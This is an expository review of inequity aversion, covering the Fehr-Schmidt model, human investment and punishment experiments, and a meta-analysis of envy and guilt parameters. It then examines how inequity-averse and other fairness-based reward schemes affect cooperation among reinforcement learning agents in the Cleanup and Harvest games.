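Pairs that shared achieved 72 per cent of the efficient surplus in one main treatment and 77 per cent in the other. B invested one or two units less than the full amount, and A invested more than three units less.

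### Why a mixture of types fits best

Under equal sharing, a selfish A would invest 1 whatever B had invested. Instead, each extra unit from B raised A's investment by an average of 0.89 units in the joint start and 0.81 in the sole start. This is evidence that A cares about fairness, because A moved last, would not meet B again and still gave up money. B's high investment is not evidence that B does. At the joint-start rate, each extra unit earned B 11 × 1.89 − 12, or about 8.8 points, so a selfish B who anticipated A's response would also invest 10.

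The results also don't fit the assumption that everyone is fair-minded. If all subjects disliked inequality enough, both parties would invest 10 under any form of ownership, and an owner would offer the wage of 220 that makes this possible. In fact, the average wage offer was 62, and hired Bs invested almost nothing. Even under equal sharing, about 30 per cent of As invested the minimum.

A mixture of selfish and fair people explains why sharing did better than sole ownership and still fell short of 200. The size of the investments is harder to explain. With 60 per cent selfish and 40 per cent fair, as Fehr and colleagues assume, B should invest 6.4 on average and A 3.2, which is far too little. The distribution from Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 article fits better, implying averages of 9.1 for B and 6.7 for A, compared with observed averages of 8.9 and 6.5 in the sole start. Some of this agreement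 is probably luck, because the prediction is the same for the joint start, where B invested only 7.7. About a quarter of Bs there also chose something between 1 and 10, which the linear model does not predict.

The working paper presents inequity aversion as the explanation. In the abstract of the 2008 journal version, Fehr and colleagues more cautiously describe the results as "largely consistent" with approaches that focus on how selfish and fair players interact. This seems the better reading, since a player A who returns kindness for kindness would also match B. The experiment cannot separate this motive from inequity aversion because every B chose freely.

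A concern for total welfare explains the results less well. It would not make A's investment depend on B's, but A players in the experiment generally invested the minimum after B had done so.

Sole ownership shows that people are less willing to reduce inequality when they must give up more to do so. In the joint start, Bs who bought the project paid an average of 121 points, almost all of the 122 they could expect to earn if A then invested 1. They ended up with 18.5 points each, while the As who sold ended up with about 98. These As could have narrowed the gap by 34 points for every 12 they gave up, but 72 per cent invested the minimum. Under equal sharing, where giving up one point closes a gap of 12, most As did so. The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts this difference if most people feel some guilt but not much, because the *β* required is 1/12 under equal sharing and about 0.35 under sole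 ownership.

There is also a selection problem, because the subjects chose their form of ownership. The control treatment gives some idea of its size. Pairs in which B refused to buy faced the same investment game as pairs in which A never tried to sell, but A invested 3.9 instead of 6.1. As who asked for a high price may have been more selfish to begin with, or the refusal may have annoyed them. The pairs with a refused sale produced a surplus of 102, slightly less than the pairs in which B bought the project. Some of the apparent benefit of sharing must therefore come from the kind of person who chooses to share. Randomly assigning ownership would have been a cleaner way to measure this effect.

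### Promises and threats in hold-up experiments

The Munich subjects knew how they would split the returns before they invested. In a hold-up problem, they would have had to bargain afterwards, so fairness could encourage investment only by influencing the bargain. Fehr and colleagues list several earlier experiments in which it did. In one of them, Steven Hackett found that people who had invested more received larger shares later. This encourages investment, but it suggests a norm of rewarding contributions, not just a dislike of unequal payoffs. In some other experiments, a preference for equality has reduced investment.

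Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Is There a Hold-up Problem?*, had a seller decide whether to invest and then bargain with a buyer through Nash's demand game. Both parties simultaneously name the amount they want, and they get it only if the two demands fit within the total. Many divisions are equilibria, including some that repay the investment generously, so even a selfish seller might invest. But each party has to guess which division the other has in mind. Without communication they often guessed wrong, and investment was low. Coordination improved but remained imperfect when one side could send a message, and the pairs that coordinated mostly settled on fair divisions. Sellers did at least as well when the buyer sent the message as when they sent it themselves.

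Fairness may have helped these pairs only because it singled out one of many possible divisions. Two selfish people could use it in the same way, just as strangers who have to meet in a city might both go to the main station. Agreement on an equal split is therefore weak evidence that either person dislikes inequality.

In *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004), Ellingsen and Johannesson studied a game in which the buyer makes an offer and the seller accepts or refuses. Promises by buyers and threats by sellers both reduced the hold-up problem. Sellers relied on their own threats as much as on buyers' promises when deciding whether to invest, but the promises were more credible. The economists explain this with a model in which people care about fairness and about doing what they said they would.

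The supplier example shows how the two concerns combine. The supplier spends 60 on retooling, the parts are worth 100, and a price of 80 leaves each side with 20. Suppose breaking a promise lowers utility by *k* points.

1. **A promise.** The buyer has promised to pay 80. By paying 1 instead, a selfish buyer gains 79 and so keeps the promise only if *k* is at least 79. A buyer with a *β* of 0.4 gains the same 79 but moves 158 points ahead, which costs about 63 in guilt. A *k* of 16 is then enough.
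2. **A threat.** The supplier has threatened to refuse anything below 80, and the buyer offers 70. Refusing costs a selfish supplier 70. It also widens the gap between the two, from 20 points to 60, because the supplier is left with −60 and the buyer with nothing. A supplier with an *α* of 1 therefore loses 110 by refusing and needs a *k* of at least 110 to go through with it.

So a dislike of inequality makes the promise more credible but weakens the threat. Envy makes a threat more credible only at prices too low to cover the supplier's costs. Guilt and promises work better together. A buyer with a *β* of 0.4 would break the agreement if there were no penalty for breaking their word, and a selfish buyer would break it unless that penalty were large.

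Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz later tested whether formal contracts can solve the hold-up problem where goodwill does not.

### When equality and total welfare conflict

In the two-party project with equal shares, A makes the pair both richer and more equal by matching B's investment, so we can't tell from A's investment whether A wanted more money for the pair or more equality. Faravelli, Kirchkamp and Rainer (2010), in *Social Welfare versus Inequality Concerns in an Incomplete Contract Experiment*, designed a project in which the two aims conflict.

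Their 146 subjects, at the University of Jena, each had 500 units per round and chose how much to invest, in steps of 50. The partners invested simultaneously, which removes any chance to reciprocate within a round, and changed partners after every round. Player *i* earned

$$500 - I_i + \pi_i\,\theta\,(I_A I_B)^{h},$$

where $I_i$ is the player's investment, $\pi_i$ is their share of the output, and *θ* and *h* are constants. Because the investments are multiplied together, each is worth more when the other is high. Subjects played ten rounds with nearly equal shares and ten in which the strong player received 71 or 75 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

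Under unequal shares the weak player is behind, and any extra investment by the weak player mostly benefits the strong one. A weak player can narrow the gap only by investing less. For an envious weak player, the effective share of the output is not $1-\pi$ but

$$(1-\pi) - \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,\pi,$$

where *π* is the strong player's share. With a *π* of 0.708 and an *α* of only 0.5, the effective share falls from 0.292 to 0.056. If the strong player's investment stayed at its selfish level, such a player would cut their own investment by more than 90 per cent. The strong player, expecting this, would invest less as well. Faravelli and colleagues show that when both players are inequity-averse and mind being behind more than being ahead, both invest less than selfish players would. If both care about total welfare, both invest more.

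The subjects invested more than in the selfish equilibrium. Weak players invested about 26 to 39 extra units, depending on the version, and strong players about 80 to 100. Under nearly equal shares the excess was about 75 to 120 units. Both members of a pair exceeded the equilibrium in about half of the pairings with unequal shares and in two-thirds of those with nearly equal shares. Unequal shares still reduced total investment, as selfish theory predicts. The extra investment also made the outcome less equal, raising the ratio of the strong player's payoff to the weak player's 5.4 per cent above its level in the selfish equilibrium.

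Faravelli and colleagues conclude that even disadvantaged players care more about total welfare than about equality. The result is strong evidence against widespread envy in this game, but weaker evidence that the disadvantaged are generous. The two players' investments reinforce each other, so even a selfish weak player has a reason to invest more when the strong player does. The strong players' extra investment raises the weak player's selfish best reply by about 20 units, from just over 90, according to the payoff formula. This increase accounts for at least half of what the weak players added, and they did expect their partners to invest more than the equilibrium amount. The strong players' behaviour is harder to explain by self-interest. Many chose the best reply to what they expected, but another large group invested everything they had.

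In the final ten rounds, the subjects voted on the sharing rule, and the nearly equal split applied only if both players voted for it. Weak players almost always did. In the version where a selfish strong player should have refused, about two-thirds of strong players voted for it at least once. Again, generosity doesn't fully explain this, because 43 per cent of these players had earned more under equal shares in the earlier rounds.

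Simpler choices also show a concern for total welfare. Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, describe an experiment by Charness and Rabin in which half the subjects gave up 25 units of their own payoff to raise another person's from 400 to 750, although this left them with less than the other person. They also report that most economics and business students preferred a larger total to a more equal division, while students in other fields and junior bank employees mostly preferred equality. Students from one faculty are therefore a poor guide to how people in general would invest.

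### Punishing those who do not contribute

Experiments that allow punishment can reveal a motive that the investment experiments do not, because people who care only about total welfare would not pay to punish anyone. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known of these experiments in 2000. Fehr and Schmidt had compared their calibrated model's predictions with an early version of the results.

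Groups of four played a public goods game in which each member had 20 tokens per round and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member. Without punishment, contributions fell from round to round and ended close to zero among people who changed groups every round. These people contributed about a fifth of their tokens on average, while people who stayed in the same group contributed nearly two-fifths. When subjects could punish each other by paying to reduce another member's earnings after seeing the contributions, the averages rose to nearly three-fifths in changing groups and more than four-fifths in fixed ones.

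Punishment reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the person punished, so higher contributions do not necessarily mean greater efficiency. In the early rounds, groups earned less with punishment than without it. They earned more only in later rounds, when the threat of punishment was usually enough to keep contributions up.

The contributions of people who faced punishment are weak evidence of their own preferences, because a selfish person would also contribute if the threat were credible. It is harder to explain why others paid to punish them, even in groups that would never meet again. The motive could be envy, as in the Fehr-Schmidt model, or negative reciprocity, the wish to harm those who have behaved badly. The two are hard to separate here because the people who behaved worst had also earned the most.

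### How large are *α* and *β* in people?

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates of the two parameters from 40 articles. This kind of meta-analysis gives more weight to precise estimates and accounts for the similarity between estimates from the same study.

| | *α* (being behind) | *β* (being ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.47 | 0.33 |
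| 95 per cent interval | 0.30 to 0.64 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Unweighted median | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Mean in individual choices | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Mean in strategic games | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Mean corrected for selective reporting | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution | 0.85 | 0.32 |

Mean guilt in the 1999 distribution was close to the meta-analysis estimate, but mean envy was almost twice as high. Another version of the meta-analysis, which Fehr and Charness cite, gives nearly the same means (0.43 for envy and 0.34 for guilt).

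The estimate for *β* is much more reliable than the estimate for *α*. Nearly 40 per cent of the *α* estimates are zero or negative, which would mean that people who are behind don't mind it or are even glad when the other person gains. Only 15 per cent of the *β* estimates are zero or negative. Almost all of the variation in both parameters comes from real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The estimates vary by place as well as by task. Subjects in southern Europe had an average *β* of about 0.48, compared with 0.28 in northern Europe and the United States.

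The difference between tasks affects how to interpret *α*. In an individual choice, one person divides money and the other can do nothing, so there is no behaviour to reward or punish. In a strategic game such as the ultimatum game, a low offer gives the responder less than the proposer and also treats them badly. The average *α* is more than three times as high in strategic games, and Nunnari and Pozzi take this as support for the view that *α* in these games captures reciprocity as well as a concern for equality. If so, the figure of 0.24 is closer to a pure dislike of having less, and much of what looks like envy in bargaining is a response to how the other person behaved. This would also help explain why Faravelli and colleagues found so little sign of envy among weak players, whose disadvantage came from the rules rather than their partners.

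Two of the assumptions in the 1999 article look doubtful. Fehr and Schmidt required *α* to be at least as large as *β*, but *α* was larger in only about 40 per cent of the studies' paired estimates, and the order of the two means reverses after the correction for selective reporting. They also assumed that envy and guilt are positively correlated, but the correlation across the paired estimates is 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, and Blanco and colleagues found no clear relationship in their subjects either.

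Average fairness preferences favour investment in the two-party project under equal sharing. The average *β* of 0.33 is four times the 1/12 that a second mover needs to match, and even the lower value from strategic games is well above 1/12. A first mover with the average *α* of 0.47 should invest if the chance that the partner will match is above 40 per cent. With the higher *α* from strategic games, the threshold is 52 per cent. In Munich, about 70 per cent of second movers invested more than the minimum. A hired worker, however, needs both a generous wage and a *β* of about 0.35 to invest for the owner's benefit, and the average *β* is slightly below that level.

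## How does inequity aversion change what reinforcement learners do?

Subjects in the Munich experiment knew the payoffs and could work out how a partner was likely to respond, whereas reinforcement learners have to discover both by trial and error. Hughes and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind asked whether a dislike of inequality would also help these learners cooperate. Verbeeck, Parent and Nowé had already built inequity-averse learners in 2002, but only for games where the situation never changes between moves. Hughes and colleagues wanted agents that move around a small world, where the results of a choice may appear hundreds of steps later.

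### Rewards that arrive at different times

The Fehr-Schmidt formula needs one final payoff per player, whereas an agent in a grid game receives a stream of small rewards, most of them zero. Suppose two agents take turns picking apples and end up with the same number. If we apply the formula at each step, whoever has just picked an apple is ahead by 1 and the other is behind by 1. Both agents incur penalties throughout the game, although neither pulls ahead over time. Applying the formula to the final totals avoids this problem, but the penalty then arrives long after the behaviour that caused it.

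Hughes and colleagues compare running sums in which old rewards gradually fade. Agent *i*'s sum at step *t* is

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t,$$

where $r_i^t$ is its material reward at that step, *γ* is the discount factor and *λ* sets how quickly old rewards fade. The agent trains on the subjective reward

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\{e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0\} - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\{e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0\}.$$

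A misprint in the published article's guilt term makes it compare agent *j*'s sum with itself. The equation above follows the corrected form in *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026), which also starts every sum at zero.

This example has five agents and sets *γλ* to 0.9, a value chosen only for illustration. A, B and C have been picking apples, while D and E have been cleaning a river. A now picks one more apple, and no other agent receives anything.

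| Agent | Sum before | Reward | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is ahead of B and C by 1 and of D and E by 5.5, so its average lead over the four other agents is 3.25. If A has a *β* of 0.05 and no envy, its penalty is about 0.16 and its subjective reward is 0.84. D is behind A by 5.5 and behind B and C by 4.5, so its average deficit across the four other agents is 3.625. With an *α* of 5, D's subjective reward is about −18.1.

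B picks nothing at this step, but with a *β* of 0.05 it still incurs a penalty of 0.11 for its lead over D and E. The fairness term applies at every step until the gap closes or fades, so it can add up to much more than *β* suggests. If an agent is already ahead of everyone, an extra apple increases its lead by 1 now, by 0.9 at the next step, by 0.81 at the one after, and so on. The total penalty for that apple is

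$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma\lambda},$$

or slightly less if the learner discounts later steps. This comes to 0.5 in the example. If *γλ* were 0.95, it would be 1, which is all the apple is worth.

Each agent trains its own neural network on its own subjective reward, using the A3C algorithm. The network chooses actions and estimates future reward, and actions that turn out better than estimated become more likely. An agent sees only the 15-by-15 area of squares around it, but it also observes everybody's running sum. Demir and colleagues point out that this information is often unavailable outside a simulation.

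### Cleaning and restraint as investments

Hughes and colleagues tested the agents in two five-player games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, the investment is the time an agent spends cleaning the river. Waste appears with a probability of 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the river. Apples stop growing at that level, and every episode starts with that much waste.

In Harvest, agents invest by leaving some apples unpicked, because apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Hughes and colleagues give the following growth rates.

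| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0 | never |

An agent that leaves a few apples on a patch gives up reward now, and any agent nearby can pick the apples that grow there later. If the first agent strips the patch instead, it keeps everything it picks, but all five agents lose the future harvest.

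Both games also let agents fine each other by firing a beam. If the beam hits, the agent that fired it loses 1 point and the target loses 50, but there is no penalty for a miss.

To check that Cleanup and Harvest are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained groups with some agents forced to cooperate or defect. In Cleanup they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small share of the group's reward. In Harvest they prevented some agents from picking where apples were scarce. The average payoffs met the definition of a sequential social dilemma in both games.

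### What the agents learned

In their main experiments, Hughes and colleagues compared selfish agents with agents that had one form of inequity aversion. "Guilty" agents have a positive *β*, and "envious" agents have a positive *α*. These names are used for convenience and don't imply that the agents have feelings.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | poor outcome for the group | poor outcome for the group |
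| Guilty | large improvement when all five are guilty | small improvement when all five are guilty |
| Envious | no improvement | large improvement, even with one envious agent among five |

In the successful Cleanup groups, two of the five guilty agents regularly removed large amounts of waste, which let the others spend more time in the orchard. The agents therefore divided the labour rather than contributing equally.

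Hughes and colleagues present the returns as training curves. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) later gave numerical values for these returns in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, to compare them with their own agents' returns.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents trained by Jaques and colleagues | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse agents from Hughes and colleagues | 275 | 750 |

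By this comparison, inequity aversion roughly tripled the group's reward in Cleanup and raised it by about 55 per cent in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues do not specify which type of inequity-averse agent earned these rewards, but the results suggest guilty agents in Cleanup and envious ones in Harvest. The selfish agents were trained and tuned separately, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the exact ratios.

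A high group reward in Harvest does not always mean that the agents cooperated. Sometimes one agent never learns to pick apples, which leaves more for the other four and makes it easier for them to harvest sustainably. Jaques and colleagues excluded such runs, as Hughes and colleagues had done.

The conference reviewers of Hughes and colleagues' article disagreed about how far the results would generalise. One suspected that the selected games and settings favoured the method, but raised their score after reading the reply. Another thought that the running sum would let researchers try out many other social preferences in learning agents, but asked why anyone who controlled all the agents would not train them on the group's total reward. Hughes and colleagues answer in their supplement that they wanted to study how cooperation emerges among individuals with their own rewards, and that training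 on a shared reward would assume this problem away. They add that a shared reward becomes harder to learn from as the group grows, because each agent receives credit for things it had no part in.

### Why guilt works in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

A guilty agent that is ahead in Cleanup can reduce its penalty by cleaning the river, because it collects no apples while it cleans and the apples that grow as a result go to others. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents quickly learn to do this by trial and error, because cleaning is the fastest way to reduce the penalty.

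Guilt does not help at the start of an episode, when nobody has any apples. All sums are zero, so the fairness term is too, just as two parties who both invest 1 have nothing to feel guilty about. Some agent has to clean for another reason, such as random exploration, before there is any inequality to cause guilt.

Envy penalizes the wrong agents in Cleanup, because the agents that clean are the ones that fall behind, as D does in the example. D can reduce the penalty by leaving the river to pick apples with the others. It can also fine the agents picking apples, but a fine removes no waste and does not in itself make cleaning more rewarding.

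In Harvest, guilt is a much less consistent signal for agents. Who is ahead depends on where the remaining apples are, and this changes quickly. A restrained agent standing in a rich patch may be ahead of a greedy one that has already stripped its own. Hughes and colleagues therefore describe guilt as a noisy guide to sustainable behaviour.

Envy leads agents to use the fine. Suppose an envious agent with an *α* of 5 has a running sum of 2, three others also have 2, and a fast-picking neighbour has 10. The envious agent is 8 behind its neighbour, which lowers its subjective reward by 10 points at every step. If it fines the neighbour, it loses one point and the neighbour's sum drops to −40. The envious agent is then 1 behind each of the other three, which lowers its subjective reward by only 3.75. Ignoring the fading of old rewards, the agent is 5.25 points better off after one step, even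 counting the point it lost by fining.

The neighbour has lost the equivalent of 50 apples. It can avoid further fines by picking more slowly or staying away from the envious agent, and either response reduces harvesting in that patch. One envious agent can therefore change the behaviour of four selfish ones, whereas guilt changes only the behaviour of the agent that has it.

A single enforcer can also be enough in the Fehr-Schmidt model. In these games, a fine takes 1 from the enforcer's reward and 50 from the target's, so the enforcer loses only 0.02 for each 1 it takes away. In a five-player public goods game with this ratio, one enforcer could deter free-riding with an *α* of only about 0.09, provided it was willing to contribute when the others did. Harvest is more complicated, but the theory gives some reason to expect the same result there.

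Hughes and colleagues also offer a more formal argument about the short run, before the benefits of cooperation have arrived. Suppose a cooperator earns *c* and a defector earns a larger amount *d*, and *x* out of *N* agents cooperate. In a large group, a defector with guilt *β* has a utility of

$$d - \beta\,(d-c)\,\frac{x}{N}.$$

A cooperator is not ahead of anyone, so its utility is still *c*. Cooperating is therefore better only when *βx/N* is greater than 1.

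A guilt penalty that applies only once can never make cooperation the better choice if *β* is below 1, the limit that Fehr and Schmidt set, because in the short run a cooperator gives up reward without yet helping anyone. A learning agent's total guilt can exceed this limit because the penalty for each apple repeats. If *β* is 0.05 and *γλ* is 0.975, the total guilt for each apple is 2, and cooperation becomes the better choice once more than half of the group cooperates.

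Guilt therefore works only if some agents already cooperate. According to Hughes and colleagues, several agents learn to cooperate early in Cleanup but not in Harvest, where agents first learn to pick apples quickly. The formula also helps explain why a few guilty agents are not enough in Cleanup, where selfish partners can exploit them.

Envious agents can, however, fine fast pickers. If fines fall mainly on defectors, defecting becomes less attractive than cooperating when defectors are common, but it remains attractive when nearly everyone cooperates, so the predicted outcome is a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Hughes and colleagues assume that fines fall mainly on defectors, although they suggest two reasons why this might happen: agents may behave more cooperatively to avoid an enforcer, and enforcers may avoid fining each other for fear of retaliation. They also assume that payoffs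 change linearly with the number of cooperators, which one conference reviewer found hard to justify.

### Does the timing of the penalty matter?

An agent that overharvests gets an apple immediately, but the patch becomes barren much later, so the agent may not learn to connect the two. This is the problem of temporal credit assignment. Picking the apple also puts the agent ahead of others right away, so an inequity-averse agent is penalized while it is still overharvesting. Hughes and colleagues therefore describe inequity aversion as an "early warning system" for harm to the group.

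To test this, they delayed the fairness term for guilty agents in Cleanup, measuring the group's return, and for envious agents in Harvest, measuring how many apples the group ate. The delay removed the benefit in Cleanup. In Harvest, envious agents learned to police overharvesting effectively only when the penalty coincided with the overharvesting.

The result is good evidence that these learners need a prompt penalty. If fairness worked only by making unequal outcomes less valuable, a far-sighted agent should also respond to a late penalty. The result also fits the explanation of how fines work in Harvest, since an envious agent penalized late may fine whoever is nearby then instead of the agent that picked too much.

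But the test does not show that selfish agents fail because they cannot connect cleaning with the apples it produces. A selfish agent that had fully learned this connection would still do better if another agent did the cleaning. The agents that Guo and colleagues trained on a common reward learned to clean without any special signal at the moment of cleaning. Inequity aversion seems to help in two ways, by changing which outcomes are rewarded and by giving agents earlier feedback. The delay experiment mainly supports the second.

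### The cost of fines

Each fine reduces the group's material payoff by 51 points, 50 from the target and 1 from the agent that imposes it. An apple is worth 1 point, so the group must pick 51 more apples to make up for each fine. If the Harvest score of 750 is the total for one episode, as seems likely from its size, 15 fines would remove more points than that.

Hughes and colleagues report that envious groups lost "huge amounts" to fines, based on the gap between the number of apples the groups ate and their final return. Even after these losses, envious groups did much better than selfish ones, so the fines were better than no restraint at all. But they were a wasteful way to achieve restraint, and looking only at how many apples survived would exaggerate the gain.

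Human groups also lost money to punishment at first, until the threat alone was usually enough. In the Fehr-Schmidt equilibrium, nobody has to carry out the threat because every player foresees the punishment. A learner has to be fined before it can learn to avoid fines, and it still occasionally tries greedy behaviour. Envious agents also punish whoever is ahead, which may include an agent that harvested carefully and was lucky.

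In Cleanup, agents that disliked earning more than others cooperated without needing fines, so their group kept the whole gain from the extra apples. However, the group needed many more agents with this preference than groups that relied on fines did.

### Giving and taking apples

Hughes and colleagues wanted to know whether the same reward would reproduce what people do in simple sharing experiments. In the dictator game, most people give the other player between 10 and 50 per cent of the money, whereas a selfish player would give nothing.

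Hughes and colleagues built three small games in which two agents pick apples in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button:

- **Dictate apples.** The agent on the left has all the apples. Its button sends every apple it has not yet eaten to the other room.
- **Give apples.** The agent on the left has twice as many apples as the one on the right. Its button adds apples to the other room and costs it nothing.
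- **Take apples.** The agent on the left again has twice as many. The agent on the right has a button that removes all the apples the other has not yet eaten, without gaining any itself.

Selfish agents did not press the button in any of the games. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often in Dictate apples and Give apples, and envious agents pressed it in Take apples.

Dictate apples is the most informative of the three because it is the only one in which the agent loses anything by pressing the button. Even slight guilt is a reason to press in Give apples, as is even slight envy in Take apples. An agent in Dictate apples also has to time its press, since it can share equally only by eating half of the apples and then sending the rest. The guilty agents resemble human dictators in that they give away apples they could have kept. Their button presses are much weaker evidence that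 they would give the same amounts as people, or that the amounts would vary between agents as they do between people.

### How do the agents' preferences compare with people's?

Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with an *α* of 5 and a *β* of 0.05. The human averages from the meta-analysis are 0.47 and 0.33. Taken at face value, these weights give the agents more than ten times as much envy as people and less than a sixth as much guilt.

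The scales differ, though, because the human estimates apply to a single comparison of final payoffs, while an agent receives its penalty at every step. One way to convert the agents' weights is to divide them by 1 − *γλ*, which gives the total penalty for a lead or shortfall of one apple as it fades.

| *γλ* | Total envy weight | Total guilt weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no memory) | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 33 | 0.33 |
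| 0.9 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 |
| Human mean | 0.47 | 0.33 |

An agent with a *β* of 0.05 can therefore have as much guilt as the average person, or considerably more, depending on how long it remembers past rewards. The sharing test also suggests that 0.05 may understate an agent's guilt. If the guilty agents in Dictate apples also had a *β* of 0.05, repetition must have made their guilt about ten times stronger, because giving requires a *β* of 0.5 in the Fehr-Schmidt model.

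Envy is different because the conversion can only increase it. Even with no memory of past rewards, an *α* of 5 is higher than the 4 of the most envious tenth of people in Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution. The Harvest result is therefore not evidence that ordinary human envy would have the same effect. Much less envy may well be enough, since agents lose little reward by imposing fines, but a search for the best setting does not identify the smallest one that works.

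Economists estimate *α* and *β* from people's choices, whereas Hughes and colleagues searched for the weights that made groups of agents most successful. Their results show that some forms of inequity aversion can produce cooperation among learners, but not whether a group with typical human preferences would cooperate.

### A later test with two agents

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained inequity-averse agents in two-player versions of both games as a baseline for their own method. They made Cleanup harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time. The table shows their results for ten training runs in Cleanup, with equality on a scale from 0 to 1.

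| Cleanup, two agents | Selfish | Inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Group reward per step | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Cleaning actions per step | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Equality of rewards | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Runs in which both agents cleaned | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The inequity-averse pairs were much more equal but hardly more productive, and they cleaned no more than the selfish pairs. Wei and colleagues found that the agent that did not clean mostly reduced its lead by leaving some apples for its partner. This weakens the claim that guilt gives agents an unambiguous reason to clean, because an agent can also close the gap by collecting fewer apples, which does nothing to maintain the river.

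The smaller group may partly explain the difference from the earlier study. In all ten selfish runs, one agent cleaned while the other picked apples, so these pairs had already avoided the complete collapse that can happen when nobody cleans. The implementation may also matter. Wei and colleagues describe their agents as comparing rewards at the previous step. If the agents did this without a running sum, the penalty would have been noisier and weaker.

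In Harvest, the inequity-averse pair earned 0.43 per step and the selfish pair 0.49. Both pairs stripped the map of apples, but their rewards were nearly equal, with equality scores of 0.93 and 0.99, so guilt and envy had little inequality to act on. Wei and colleagues used only one random seed for this game, so the 0.06 difference in earnings could easily be due to chance.

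## Do other fairness objectives produce more cooperation than inequity aversion?

Since 2018, researchers have tried several other ways to make learning agents take account of one another's rewards. Some reward an agent when its partners are rewarded, some set a target for how the group's rewards should be divided, and some do both. Training every agent on the group's reward is the simplest alternative to inequity aversion, so it is a useful benchmark for the others.

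### Training every agent on the group's reward

Suppose each agent's subjective reward is the group's average reward, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j r_j$. An apple then counts the same whoever eats it, so cleaning the river raises the cleaner's subjective reward and the dilemma disappears. Like an inequity-averse agent, each agent needs to know everyone's reward.

One common objection to training agents on the joint return, which Hughes and colleagues also raised, is that it makes it hard to credit an agent's own actions. If five agents pick apples at the same rate, four-fifths of each agent's reward comes from apples that the others picked. Another objection is that an idle agent still collects reward from its partners' work, so it has little reason to change. Wei and colleagues cite this problem, known as the lazy agent problem, as a reason not to use the joint return.

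Their own results only partly support this. In two-agent Cleanup, pairs trained on the group average earned 0.18 per step, compared with 0.12 for selfish pairs and 0.14 for inequity-averse ones. In Harvest they earned 0.58, compared with 0.49 for selfish pairs and 0.43 for inequity-averse ones. Pairs trained on the group average earned more than inequity-averse pairs in both games, but they divided the rewards unequally. In all ten Cleanup runs, one agent did all the cleaning and the other took nearly all the apples. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, also warn that training on the collective return encourages some agents to clean all the time.

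The benchmark by Guo and colleagues provides a test with more agents. In Cleanup, agents that gave a co-player's reward half the weight of their own earned almost twice as much as agents with the group's reward. This intermediate scheme, called reward exchange, gives agent *i* a reward of

$$u_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j,$$

where *s* is the share of its own reward that it keeps. An agent is selfish if *s* is 1 and has the group's average reward if *s* is 1/*n*. In a group of five, giving each co-player half weight means keeping a third and passing a sixth to each of the others.

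Group reward already aligns every agent's incentives with the total, so better incentives cannot explain why partial sharing did better. Clearer credit is a plausible explanation, because an agent's own apples make up more of its reward under partial sharing. The credit objection therefore seems right only as an explanation of why group reward falls short of the best result, since group reward still did far better than selfish training.

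Kim and Sycara keep an agent's own return and the group's average return as separate objectives. At each update, the agent computes how to change its policy to improve each one. If the two changes conflict, it pursues the objective with the lower current value, after removing the part of the change that would harm the other. The agent therefore prioritizes its own return when it earns less than average and the group's when it earns more. Kim and Sycara report higher social welfare than their baselines in Cleanup, Harvest and a coin game with unequal opportunities, with rewards staying fairly even. They also prove that a small enough update by the agent lowers neither objective, but a partner's update can still reduce the agent's return.

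### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how a person weighs their own outcomes against other people's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a target for learning agents. They express the division of rewards as an angle,

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),$$

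where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents. Agent *i* then trains on

$$u_i = r_i - w\,\bigl|\theta_i^{\text{target}} - \theta\bigr|,$$

where *w* is the weight on missing the target. The angle is 0° when the agent earns everything, 45° when it earns the same as the others' average, and 90° when only the others earn anything. At 75°, the others earn an average of 3.7 times as much as the agent.

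*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) notes that the formula depends only on everyone's rewards, so these agents need the same information as inequity-averse ones. McKee and colleagues smooth the rewards over time, as Hughes and colleagues did, but *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) uses unsmoothed rewards in two-player games.

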